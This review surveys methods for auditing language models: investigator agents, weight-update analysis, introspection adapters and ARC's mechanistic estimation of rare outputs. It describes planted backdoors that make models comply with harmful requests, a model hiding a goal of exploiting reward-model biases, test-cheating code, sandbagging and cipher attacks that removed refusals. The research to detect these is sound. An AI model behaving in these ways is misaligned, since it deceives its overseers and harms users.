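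One reason is that the investigator didn't use the tools much. In two thirds of the runs where it could ask for plain-text continuations but had to write the openings itself, it never asked for one. It also used prefilling badly. Prefilling means writing the start of the target's reply, which can draw out something the target would otherwise avoid, but the investigator often chose words the target would probably have written anyway. Automatically generating many varied inputs with another model solved much of this problem.

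Misleading evidence also distracted the investigator from questions that would have worked. Steering a model towards honesty made it report faults it didn't have, and the investigator spent its time following these up. Its success rate with honesty steering was 22.3%, well below the rate for chat alone. Ready-made summaries of test conversations had a similar effect. Investigators that read them asked the target about a third as many questions as those with chat alone, and often asked about suspicions raised by the summaries.

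It is easier to recognise evidence for a known behaviour than to think of the behaviour. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which is a good clue for someone who already suspects cheating, but the investigator responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. It had the same trouble when the evidence was in plain text. When summaries described a model becoming increasingly enthusiastic over a conversation, it concluded that the model was sycophantic.

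A stronger investigator might make better use of the same tools, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. But even a strong investigator can get little from a tool if its output doesn't contain the answer.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested white-box tools with much stronger investigators, on naturally occurring behaviour. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a programming function that returns numbers from 2 to 11, and it gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 replies. After the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30 replies, so the original names had apparently misled it.

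The researchers turned many such cases into prediction questions. An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and estimated the probability that a particular edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. The researchers had already tried each edit. They counted an edit as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's frequency changed by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the frequency changed by 15 or less.

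Some investigators could also use activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, or a model trained to describe activations in ordinary language. None of these tools improved on reading the conversation alone, for either target model. Investigators based on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got the same result. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night tuning the prompts and settings for each tool, but that didn't help.

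The outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. Among cases where the edit changed the behaviour, only 0.6% of the natural-language descriptions included an explicit claim that one caused the other.

All three kinds of tool had helped investigators find planted behaviours in earlier studies. The tools may work only on planted behaviours, but the difference between the tasks could also explain the results. Naming a model's general tendency requires finding a theme, which activations often reveal, whereas investigators can predict the effect of an edit only if they know what caused a particular reply. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask investigators to predict the effects of edits on models with planted behaviours as well.

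### The main directions of a weight update

Investigators can also examine the weight update, which contains everything that fine-tuning changed. This includes behaviour that appears only after a secret phrase, which ordinary test prompts would miss.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, introduced a method called WeightWatch, which breaks the update into its main directions. If ΔW is the change in one weight matrix, a standard technique called singular value decomposition rewrites it as a sum:

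ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

For an activation vector a, the update therefore adds

ΔW·a = σ₁(v₁·a)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·a)u₂ + …

to the matrix's output. Each v is a pattern the update responds to, each u is the direction it writes in response, and σ measures the strength. The terms come in order of strength, so the first few show where fine-tuning changed the matrix most.

WeightWatch keeps the top 20 output directions from each of two matrices in every layer. It runs the model on ordinary conversations and records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between the activations and each direction. When a new input produces a similarity outside one of these ranges, WeightWatch raises an alarm and widens the range.

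If n ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the latest has a 1/n chance of having the highest similarity to a given direction and a 1/n chance of having the lowest. With t directions, the chance that it triggers a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n, which falls as the model handles more conversations.

In nine tests on models with backdoors (secret triggers that make a model comply with harmful requests), WeightWatch detected 93% to 100% of the triggered replies the first time they appeared, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. It also detected 36% to 95% of questions on topics that training had supposedly removed from three other models.

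An alarm shows that an input has activated something fine-tuning changed, but a person still has to work out what. Zhong and Raghunathan did this for ordinary chat versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama. They found signs of training on mathematics, emoji, Chinese ideological content and prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and checked their findings about OLMo against its public training data. Minder and colleagues' averages showed almost no trace of chat training. Averaging over unrelated text may hide changes that matter only in a few contexts, while WeightWatch keeps each direction separate.

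Converting the main directions directly into words is less informative. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) tested this on three updates from training a model to play a text game. For every update, most of the game's command words ranked first for at least one direction in some layer. Finding a relevant word therefore doesn't distinguish one update from another, because there are many layers and directions to search and each direction has two signs.

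### Training a model to describe its own update

Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, classify updates from their numbers alone, but researchers who want a description in words usually run the updated model and train it to give one. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, do this with a method called diff interpretation tuning. It uses LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that reduces computation by limiting each matrix's update to the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, the simplest LoRA update has 10,000 adjustable numbers instead of 25 million. A LoRA update is also called an adapter because people can attach it to a model or remove it.

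The training works as follows:

1. Choose a topic, such as the NBA, and have a language model answer questions in the style of a fan.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the original model on these answers, so that it brings up the NBA only when a message starts with a secret code. This produces an update Δᵢ.
3. Attach a second adapter, A, to the same copy and ask what topic it was trained on.
4. Adjust A to make the correct answer more likely, leaving Δᵢ fixed.
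5. Repeat this for thousands of topics, always with the same A.

In symbols, the training looks for the A that minimises

L(A) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | q, W + Δᵢ + A)

where q is the question, yᵢ is the correct answer for update i, and W is the original model. Since A is the same every time, it can't contain the answer for a new topic, which has to come from Δᵢ.

Goel and colleagues trained the adapter A on 4,660 updates and tested it on 100 new topics. Its answers averaged 4.76 on a five-point scale. The fine-tuned model's answers to the same question scored 1.21 without A, and another model's guesses at the topic after 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter worked without the secret code, and it scored almost as well when the trigger was an invisible character, which was not used in its training.

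A repeat of the experiment used updates trained on invented news stories, and the adapter had to reconstruct the headline behind them. It again beat the alternatives. But each adapter had learned to answer only one kind of question about one kind of update, so an adapter trained on topics was essentially useless for headlines, and vice versa.

### Introspection adapters

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) generalised the method with a larger model and a much wider range of planted behaviours. They trained several hundred versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Some had quirks, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context. Others had backdoors, gave harmful advice in a particular role, or followed a simple rule such as always buying the cheapest home. The researchers then trained one adapter to make them all describe their behaviour in the first person.

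They then added a round of preference optimisation to discourage invented answers. They attached the adapter to models left out of the earlier training, collected its reports, and had a judge score each report from 1 to 10. They paired reports that scored at least 7 with reports that scored at least 2 points lower, and trained the adapter to favour the higher-scoring report. Other pairs combined the true description with one of an unrelated behaviour.

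On AuditBench, an investigator using the introspection adapter succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 44% for the next-best white-box tool. This is a substantial result because the adapter wasn't trained on any of the AuditBench models, and those models had learned their behaviours in different ways.

The adapter's lead over black-box tools is less certain. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best method, while Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for the best black-box tool and 53.2% for the second best. Shenoy and colleagues cite an earlier version of AuditBench, so the benchmark's results may have changed between versions. If the adapter would still score 59% on the newer version, it leads the best black-box tool by about one point.

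The adapter also detected some attacks that would be hard to spot in the training data. Nine models had learned to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. 57.8% of the time, the adapter's reports, summarised into five guesses, revealed that the model had stopped refusing harmful requests, although they never mentioned the cipher.

### Habits without a goal

The test most relevant to reward used a reconstruction of the model from the 2025 auditing game. Its developers had trained it to exploit 52 supposed biases in reward models and to hide this objective. In its answers to 100 general questions, the model reported having 16 of the biases with the adapter and 2 without it. One of the 16 was a bias the model had learned by generalising from the others.

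The model never said that it was trying to get high scores from reward models. The adapter's training may explain this. Each example paired a model with one specific behaviour, usually a habit such as adding errors when asked to fix spelling, so the adapter had little reason to learn to look for a purpose behind many habits. Or the model may have the habits without a general goal of scoring well, even though its developers intended it to have that goal. Telling the model about a new reward-model bias and checking whether it starts to exploit that bias would help distinguish these explanations.

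This difference matters more for predicting how a model will behave than the number of habits found. The list of 16 biases helps predict what the model will do in situations those biases cover, while knowing the goal would help predict what it will do when someone introduces a reward model with different biases.

### Tendencies that were there from the start

All these adapters are designed to detect changes from an original model, but natural preferences may already be present in the original. To test this case, Shenoy and colleagues used two AuditBench models as the originals and trained new adapters on top of them. Each model's AuditBench behaviour was therefore present in every version its adapter was trained on, and the training never mentioned it.

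The two models reported their behaviour in 22% and 26% of answers when it was introduced after the adapter's training, but in only 8% and 10% when it had been present throughout that training. Without an adapter, neither model had ever disclosed its behaviour, so even the lower rates are a real signal. But the test covers only two behaviours, both planted by fine-tuning, and neither adapter had gone through the round of preference optimisation.

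False reports are a serious problem when rates are this low. When applied to the original Llama model, the adapter often reports behaviours from its training examples that the model doesn't have. In a test for deliberate underperformance, it reported such behaviour in 33.0% of answers from models that did underperform, but also in 15.8% of answers from similar models that didn't. Without ground truth, an investigator would find it hard to interpret a single suspicious report.

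The adapter's reports also depend on its training examples. Adding 100 models with harmless roles to its training reduced its rate of correct reports on AuditBench models from an average of 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suggest that the addition made it less likely to report harmful behaviour. Some of the adapter's success may therefore come from a bias toward reporting the kind of behaviour that AuditBench contains.

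*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) found that introspection adapters worked almost perfectly in some cases and failed completely in others, depending on the planted behaviour and the fine-tuning settings. Training a separate adapter for the model under investigation, using that model's own training data, roughly halved the rate of false reports. But this requires access to the training data, which outside investigators often don't have.

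Adapters can also memorise the models they are trained on. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, reduced this by averaging the weights of two models with planted behaviours and training the adapter to report both. On the smaller Qwen versions of the AuditBench models, the share of answers that named the planted behaviour rose by 4.7 percentage points, a 31% relative improvement. The gain was only 0.36 points on models trained on documents and then with KTO. Averaging gives the adapter new combinations of behaviours it has already seen, but no new kinds of behaviour.

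### Imprint Reader

In *Imprint Reader* (September 2026), Chen, Lin and Shao directly addressed the problem of invented reports. They trained a complete copy of Qwen3-14B, called the Reader, to describe updates that they temporarily added to it, instead of attaching an adapter to each fine-tuned model.

To create an update, they took a single fact or behaviour, wrote eight questions and answers that conveyed it, and trained a temporary copy of Qwen on them for 64 steps. They kept a fact only if the model couldn't answer questions about it before this training and could afterwards. They also discarded updates that failed to produce the intended behaviour. These checks rule out failed training as an explanation when the Reader fails on one of the remaining updates.

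They then added the update Δₖ to the Reader's weights θ and asked a general question, such as what it had just learned, that gave no hint of the topic. The training reduced

−log P(k | m, θ + Δₖ)

where k is the correct description and m is the question. Only θ changed. The researchers then removed the update and went on to the next one.

In every batch of 64 examples, 24 updates contained a fact, 24 contained a behaviour, and 16 were controls. Eight controls added nothing, and the correct answer was that nothing had changed. This discourages the Reader from producing a plausible description whenever someone asks for one. The other eight added random numbers, and the Reader was trained not to report anything specific for those either. Without them, it could have learned to treat any change in its weights as a new fact or behaviour.

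The Reader quickly learned to handle the controls, but they may be easy to recognise because random numbers lack the structure that training gives an update. A Reader that has learned to report nothing for noise might still report something for a real update it can't interpret. A harder control would use real updates from training on unrelated examples, with no single fact or behaviour to report.

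The researchers tested the Reader on 100 new facts and 100 new behaviours. The Reader generated 100 descriptions of each update, and the researchers counted a success if at least one was right. Even so, it succeeded on only 2% of facts and 16% of behaviours. An investigator who didn't know the answer would also have to pick the correct description out of the 100.

These figures aren't comparable with the 59% for introspection adapters. The AuditBench investigator could chat with the model and needed only one good guess out of ten, while the Reader had to give a complete description from a general question. The weight updates given to the Reader also came from only eight examples each, compared with thousands for AuditBench. This may be a more realistic test of whether small changes in a model's weights are readable.

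The Reader responds to the content of an update even when it can't describe it. The researchers measured the probability it assigned to the correct description when given the matching update, another item's update, or no update. The matching update made each token of the correct description about 13% more likely, on average, than another update of the same type did. Even the wrong update raised the probability a little compared with none, presumably because it made the Reader more likely to report something.

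The Reader may therefore be better at judging descriptions than at producing them. Chen and colleagues wrote a sentence claiming that an update had taught the model to refuse unsafe requests, and calculated which of the Reader's weights most affected the probability of that sentence. They used the result to choose 0.5% of the rows in the original Qwen model's weight matrices and set them to zero. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 57.9% to 64.1%. When they used a sentence claiming the opposite, refusals fell slightly, to 55.4%. The two sentences didn't produce the intended difference when the calculations were done with the original model instead of the Reader.

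This would suit an investigator who already suspects a particular tendency, but editing a model is an indirect test of whether the Reader can confirm a suspicion. A direct test would be to give the Reader an unknown update and a list of candidate descriptions, and count how often it ranks the true description first.

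## Predicting behaviour from weights without running the model

Introspection adapters and the Reader describe a weight update in words, but they do so by running a model that contains the update. Deriving behaviour from weights alone means calculating it without running the model.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, is trying to use a network's weights to calculate its average output over a range of inputs without running it. Some preferences can be expressed as an average of this kind. For example, if the output is 1 when a model picks the story and 0 when it picks the word list, the average is the rate at which it picks the story.

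### Competing with random samples

The obvious way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on N random inputs and average the results. The expected squared error is then the variance of the output across inputs, divided by N. This works well for common behaviour. If a model picks the story 71% of the time, 100 runs will usually estimate that rate to within about five percentage points. But if a model does something disastrous in one conversation in a billion, a million test conversations will almost certainly contain no example.

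The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of how knowing a network's structure could help estimate the rate of a rare output. In the example, an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the rate of catastrophe is (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to observe one catastrophe, whereas estimating the three conditions separately takes about 3 million. The difficult part is showing independence. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true rate would be one in a million, a trillion times higher.

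ARC conjectures that sampling never has a real advantage, and calls this the matching sampling principle. For any network, there should be an explanation of its structure, not much longer than the list of its weights, that lets an estimator do as well as N random samples in about the time those samples would take:

average of (estimate − true mean)² ≤ Var/N

ARC expects the explanation to be a formal object that may be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself. Only the estimator has to be able to use it, so people don't need to understand it.

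An explanation could satisfy this condition by containing the answer. To prevent that, ARC splits the input into a context c and a random remainder x, and asks for the model's average output over x in randomly chosen contexts. For a chat model, c might be the pair of tasks on offer and x the wording of the request. The explanation would then be too small to store a separate answer for every pair.

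The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it must deduce its estimate from the network's structure and not extrapolate from examples. For example, the
known structure might imply an average output of 0, while the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that the estimator checks. Sampling would then give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would correct its estimate for only those 100 inputs, so with 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs the estimate would stay practically zero. ARC defends this seemingly perverse result by arguing that if the network really does always output 1, a short explanation of why must exist, and the estimator should have been given it. The principle is useful only if someone can find such explanations, and ARC hopes to build them up alongside the network during training, using about as much compute as the training itself.

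A stronger version of the conjecture is false. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) conjectured in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that a mechanistic estimator could always beat sampling by a logarithmic factor. They found estimators that do so for several problems, such as estimating the share of assignments that satisfy a random logic formula. But an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim and proved it. The original principle, that a mechanistic estimator can always match sampling, is still open.

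### One neuron by hand

A single neuron is enough to show how anyone could calculate an average without running the network. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, with weights 3 and 4, followed by a ReLU. The inputs are independent and follow the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. Before the ReLU, the neuron computes

z = 3x₁ + 4x₂

The variance of z is 3² + 4² = 25, so z follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The ReLU turns the negative half of this curve into zeros and leaves the positive half alone. Averaging over the curve gives

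mean of ReLU(z) = 5/√(2π) ≈ 1.99

The error from sampling depends on the variance of the output. The average of z² is 25, and the ReLU halves this to 12.5. Subtracting the square of the mean, about 3.98, leaves a variance of about 8.52. With 100 samples, the typical error in the estimated mean is √(8.52/100), or about 0.29. Reducing it to 0.03 would take about 10,000 samples, while the formula gives the exact mean without any sampling.

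The calculation becomes approximate in the next layer. Suppose a second neuron has weights 4 and −3. Its sum also has a standard deviation of 5 and is independent of z because 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0. Let a and b be the two neurons' outputs, and suppose a neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(a − b). The difference a − b has mean 0 and variance 8.52 + 8.52 = 17.04, so its standard deviation is about 4.13. If it followed a bell curve, the mean after the ReLU would be 4.13/√(2π), or about 1.65.

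The exact answer is about 1.41. The estimate is too high because a and b are each zero half the time, so a − b is exactly zero a quarter of the time, a spike that no bell curve has. The error of 0.24 is about the typical error from 100 samples.

### Repeating the step through a network

Cumulant propagation does this kind of calculation layer by layer and also tracks how far each distribution is from a bell curve. Cumulants are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. Third-order cumulants measure lopsidedness, and fourth-order ones measure, among other things, how heavy the tails are. For a bell curve, all cumulants of third order and higher are zero.

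Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, applied the method to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. The method works as follows:

1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. For standard bell-curve inputs, all the variances are 1 and every other cumulant is 0.
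2. Multiply by the layer's weights. Cumulants of weighted sums follow exactly from those of their terms, as the variance of 25 did above.
3. Pass the cumulants through the ReLU. This step is approximate. It replaces the ReLU with a series of polynomials and drops the terms that should matter least.
4. Repeat for each layer, and read off the means at the end.

The user chooses K, the highest order to track. At a width of 256 neurons, the covariance table has about 65,000 entries, the third-order table about 17 million, and the fourth-order table about 4 billion. Many entries are duplicates, and Wu and colleagues found a way to compress the larger tables.

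The approximation is better for wide layers because each neuron adds up hundreds of terms, and such sums are usually much closer to a bell curve than a − b was. Wu and colleagues show that the average squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the width n grows. For a fixed number of layers and a strict enough accuracy target, their best algorithm needs about 1/n as much computation as sampling.

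Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm on random networks with 256 neurons per layer, using about 17 billion samples per network to find the true averages. With 4 hidden layers, the algorithm beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computation, and it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation for the same accuracy. With 2 hidden layers, the advantage was around a thousandfold. With 8 layers, tracking fourth-order cumulants was worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the algorithms are often slower than sampling, because Wu and colleagues made no serious attempt to optimise the code for hardware.

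The results for rare events matter most for ARC's purpose. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether a neuron's sum exceeded 3, so that the average output became the probability of passing. They gave the algorithm about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples would take. With that many samples, an event that happens once in 570,000 inputs will usually not appear, and guessing zero is more accurate than sampling. The algorithm's typical error for such events was under 30% of the true probability. It still beat the alternatives for events up to nearly a hundred times rarer.

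A developer could also use such estimates to train a network against a disastrous behaviour that never appears in its training examples, by reducing the behaviour's calculated probability. Ordinary training can't correct such a behaviour because it adjusts the network in response to examples. In a small test, Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 using only calculated averages. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

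### Why training makes it harder

All of these networks had random weights. This makes the calculation easier because each sum in a wide random network is close to a bell curve, with small, evenly spread deviations. Training creates structure, and might produce a neuron that responds only when forty particular inputs are active together. A method that tracks cumulants only up to the third or fourth order could easily miss such a neuron.

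In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Jacob Hilton compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so if researchers could update the estimator after each training step, they would end up with an estimator for the trained network. The update would supply "advice" about which unusual deviations have become important enough to track. ARC also reported progress on trained two-layer networks in 2025, but it has no general method for producing the advice.

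Another limitation is that Wu and colleagues' algorithm needs a mathematical formula for the distribution of inputs. The distribution of human conversations is known only through examples, and they list such distributions as an open challenge.

### A contest at 32 layers

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the problem to outsiders in 2026 with the White-Box Estimation Challenge, run with the contest platform AIcrowd. Contestants wrote programs that took the weights of a random network and estimated the average output of each neuron in the last layer. The score depended on squared error and computation, and contestants could use any method, including sampling, according to AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC strongly predicted that the best methods would avoid sampling.

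The warm-up networks had 8 layers. For Phase 1, which began on 18 June, the organisers raised this to 32 (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026) and kept the width at 256. The computing budget was enough to run each network on about 65,000 inputs.

The best methods in Phase 1 "tended to be based on variations of sampling", according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The organisers therefore made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower, with 1,024 neurons per layer and 16 layers, to give cumulant propagation a better chance. Phase 2 closed on 17 October, and no official ranking appears to be public yet.

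Participants' reports agree with the official account and help explain it. For *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, the contestant jamesrahenry (2026) surveyed 67 forum topics about the contest, with help from a language model. One entrant, Team Puffi, built an analytic method that cut the squared error of third-order cumulant propagation by 77% at layer 32, but the method's error on the same networks was still 7.94 times that of the best-known kind of structured sampling.

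Structured sampling replaces random inputs with a fixed set spread as evenly as possible in all directions. In Team Puffi's tests, this alone cut the squared error by more than half. Many entrants also used the weights to save computation, for example by skipping neurons that almost never fire.

Whether an analytic method is more accurate than plain random sampling depends on the computation budget. jamesrahenry found that a basic analytic method and plain sampling were about equally accurate on networks of this shape when the budget allowed only 512 samples. A larger budget improves the sampled estimate because it allows more samples, but an analytic method that tracks only means and covariances doesn't improve once its calculation is done. The original post of *A technique census of Phase 1* cites an analysis in which such a method's squared error was about 40 times that of plain sampling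 at the contest's full budget.

Estimates are less accurate for deeper networks because errors accumulate. According to the same post, one contestant found that a small error in the means passes from layer to layer without growing or shrinking, so errors from all 32 layers add up. The errors also partly cancel, which makes them hard to fix. When another contestant replaced the estimated variances with the true ones, the final answer became 8.5 times worse.

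Analytic methods helped as a supplement to sampling. Team Puffi calculated averages for the first nine layers and used them to correct a sampled estimate of the last layer, which reduced the squared error by 17.6%. This suggests that the practical choice may be how to combine calculation with running the network.

The survey covers only people who published their methods. After rescoring, the organisers removed the two highest-scoring entries. The new leader's error was about a fifth of what the best-known structured sampling achieves, with no published explanation. That entry might use the weights in a way nobody else found. Even so, the test networks are random, with about 2 million weights and the simplest possible inputs. The organisation expected calculation to win, but it now has evidence that sampling is hard to beat at this depth.

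### Language models that read raw weights

Researchers have also trained models to predict a network's properties from its weights. In 2020, Unterthiner and colleagues predicted the accuracy of small image classifiers from simple statistics of their weights, and Eilertsen and colleagues predicted training settings such as the optimiser. These methods find regularities across thousands of networks whose properties are already known, so researchers don't need to work out what any one network computes. Predicting preferences this way would require a large collection of models with known preferences.

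In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues reported that a general-purpose language model, GPT-6 Astra, could read weights as text without special training. Given a small network's weights, it could name the game the network played. They called reading and writing weights this way "weight-space programming", and several other teams tested it within weeks.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the complete weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters. The model had no tools and couldn't run the networks. Ahmed asked what images each network had learned to classify:

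| What the network classified | Network's accuracy | Opus 5.5's answer | Opus 5.5's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, a standard set of animals and vehicles | 82% | CIFAR-10 | 90–92% |
| The same, with the outputs reordered | 82% | CIFAR-10, but with the wrong classes | 72% |
| Japanese characters | 98% | Handwritten digits | 80–85% |
| Photos of fast food | 53–58% | CIFAR-10 | 45–60% |
| Satellite images | 99.6% | CIFAR-10 animals | 70% |

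Opus 5.5 was good at local arithmetic. It worked out from a stored running average that one network had stopped training after only three updates. The software starts this average at 1 and keeps 90% of the old value at each update, so for a unit that hardly varies, three updates leave 0.9³ = 0.729, which is close to the stored values.

It was much worse at interpreting what it found. In the original CIFAR-10 network, it correctly identified that the output weights separated four classes from the other six. When Ahmed moved the four vehicle classes to different outputs, it found the group again but assumed the outputs were in their usual order, so it described cars and trucks as deer and horses. In the satellite network, it found a feature associated with dark green that favoured one output, and concluded that the output meant "frog", when it meant trees.

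Ahmed concludes that the model combines arithmetic with memories of famous datasets. The evidence fits this conclusion, although Ahmed ran most of the tests only once. The model also had no tools, and nobody could trace 125,000 weights through several layers by hand in a single reply. The experiment therefore shows what the model does unaided, and it might do considerably better with a calculator or a programming environment.

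Evidence from other tests is also mixed. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested models on 42 tasks in reading, writing or editing weights. The best agents could read small networks without running them, but they couldn't reliably repair language models or recognise when an edit was impossible. Alvi and Arróyave (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming for Materials Science*, report more success with writing weights than with reading or editing trained networks. Networks that Opus 5.5 wrote from scratch ranked alloys better than simple formulas did, with rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 against 0.47 to 0.62. Writing draws on what the language model already knows about alloys, so this result is weak evidence that the model can discover what another network has learned.

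In *Weight Oracles* (2026), a language model with 3 billion parameters learned through specialised training to simulate a one-layer transformer from its weights, but only when the researchers broke the computation into explicit steps. Even if this worked on full-size models, it would have limited value for prediction, because simulating a network on an input is another way of running it.

Takehi and colleagues devised the most relevant test for preferences. They gave a language model the weights of two others, one of which was sycophantic. Ahmed reports that it couldn't identify the sycophantic model from the weights alone. It succeeded once it could inspect the two models' attention patterns, which exist only when a model processes an input.

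### What deriving a preference would take

Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes how ARC hopes its methods will eventually work on a powerful AI. Researchers would detect structure as training adds it to the model, turn that structure into advice for an estimator, and combine the estimator with a description of the relevant inputs to calculate the probability of some dangerous behaviour. They would then train the model to reduce that probability. A preference would fit the same scheme, as an average of the form

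p = E[f(M(x))], with x drawn from D

where M is the model, D is a distribution of prompts that offer the two tasks, and f is 1 if the model picks the story and 0 otherwise.

For a stated preference, f is easy to define because it depends only on whether the reply is "A" or "B". For a revealed preference, f also has to determine whether the model really did the task. D is harder to define because it has to specify how often each wording, option order and persona occurs. Small changes to the questionnaire can change the answer, as they did when Khan and colleagues offered GPT-4o a neutral option. Researchers can leave D vague when they run the model on a set of prompts, but they have to write it down to do the calculation.

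Researchers would also need an estimator for trained transformers. The published algorithm doesn't cover attention, and the contest's largest networks have about 17 million weights, compared with 27 billion in the Gemma model whose preferences Gilg and colleagues studied.

A hundred runs can measure an ordinary preference, such as a 71% preference for the story, reasonably well, so there would be little reason to calculate it from the weights. The calculation would be most valuable for choices that a model makes once in a million conversations, or only in situations that testers can't stage. f is also hardest to define in these cases. To estimate how often a model would undermine human control, researchers need a detector that formally tests whether an output does so, and ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could learn to fool it.

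## Access to weights compared with access to brains

Nobody can yet calculate a trained language model's preferences from its weights, and some people doubt that anyone could predict them from its training. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that AI preferences will be unpredictable even to the people who train the AI. Their main analogy is with evolution, which produced human brains and tastes. Neuroscientists have long tried to predict behaviour from brains, but they have far less access to brains than AI researchers have to models. Their results can therefore help us judge how much the extra access helps with prediction.

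### Aliens and ice cream

Suppose aliens who understood evolution thoroughly observed human ancestors long before anyone made ice cream. They could predict that people would like fat and sugar, because natural selection favours creatures that get enough energy to survive and reproduce. They might also predict a taste for salt, which the body needs. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the aliens' best guess at an ideal food would then be bear fat covered with honey and salt flakes, not ice cream.

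In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why knowing what evolution selected for isn't enough. Human ancestors had to eat well long before they understood nutrition, and evolution could link pleasure to sweetness more easily than to a concept like "healthy". Sweetness was a good proxy for nutrition until people learned to manufacture sweet food. Other proxies might have worked just as well in the ancestral environment, so the aliens couldn't tell from the goal alone which ones evolution had found.

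Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same problem with AI. Training strengthens whatever mechanism improves a model's behaviour on the training examples, and "do what helps the user" and "do what makes the user say it helped" often fit those examples equally well. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion that the preferences of a mature AI will be "practically impossible to predict". In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson paraphrases the claim as being only about what a mind will want outside the conditions that shaped it. On that reading, one could still use a chat model's training to predict much of what it does in ordinary conversations.

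### The replies

Alice Liu tested the example in *I ate bear fat, to prove a point* (2025). Liu bought a jar of rendered bear fat, added honey and salt flakes, and served it to about ten people at a writing residency. According to the version of the post in The Loop (2025), a magazine made there, six people filled in a survey, and none rated the snack below 7 out of 10. Two liked it more than ice cream, one liked both equally, and three preferred ice cream.

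Liu acknowledges that people who volunteer to eat bear fat are a very biased sample. Liu thinks the argument still has some merit, because shops sell ice cream and not bear fat, and it is easier to predict what people will enjoy if offered it than what they will usually eat. But what people usually eat also depends on farming, and cows are much easier to domesticate than bears, which weakens the example more than Liu suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about an AI powerful enough to get whatever it wants, and its behavior would depend less on practical obstacles like the supply of bears and more on its tastes.

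Other critics object to the comparison with evolution. Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, point out that natural selection can change only the genome, which contains very little of the information in a brain, whereas training adjusts every weight directly. They think a child's upbringing is a better analogy, since someone who grows up in a culture that condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too. Quintin Pope adds, in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, that ice cream didn't exist in the ancestral environment, so evolution couldn't select against a desire for it, whereas developers can punish a model for bad behaviour.

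These are good reasons to expect developers to get more of what they train for than evolution did. They are less reassuring about behaviour that developers don't think to train or test. Reward models built from Llama and Gemma kept different values after identical training, and GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after training on insecure code. Most people would not have predicted either result from the training data alone.

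An essay in Asterisk describes a theory from Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, that evolution built many intermediate rewards into the brain, for things like food, warmth and play. A reward for reproduction alone would come far too late for an animal to learn from it. Aliens who knew all these rewards would have a much better chance of predicting that humans would like ice cream, but they would probably have to examine brains to find them.

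### Reading the finished brain

The aliens in the argument know the training process but nothing about what it produced. If they had a complete working copy of a human brain, they could stimulate its taste nerves to mimic a thousand foods that nobody had yet cooked, and record its responses. They might then predict that people would like ice cream without knowing anything about evolution. The argument therefore leaves open whether someone could predict an AI's preferences from its internals after training.

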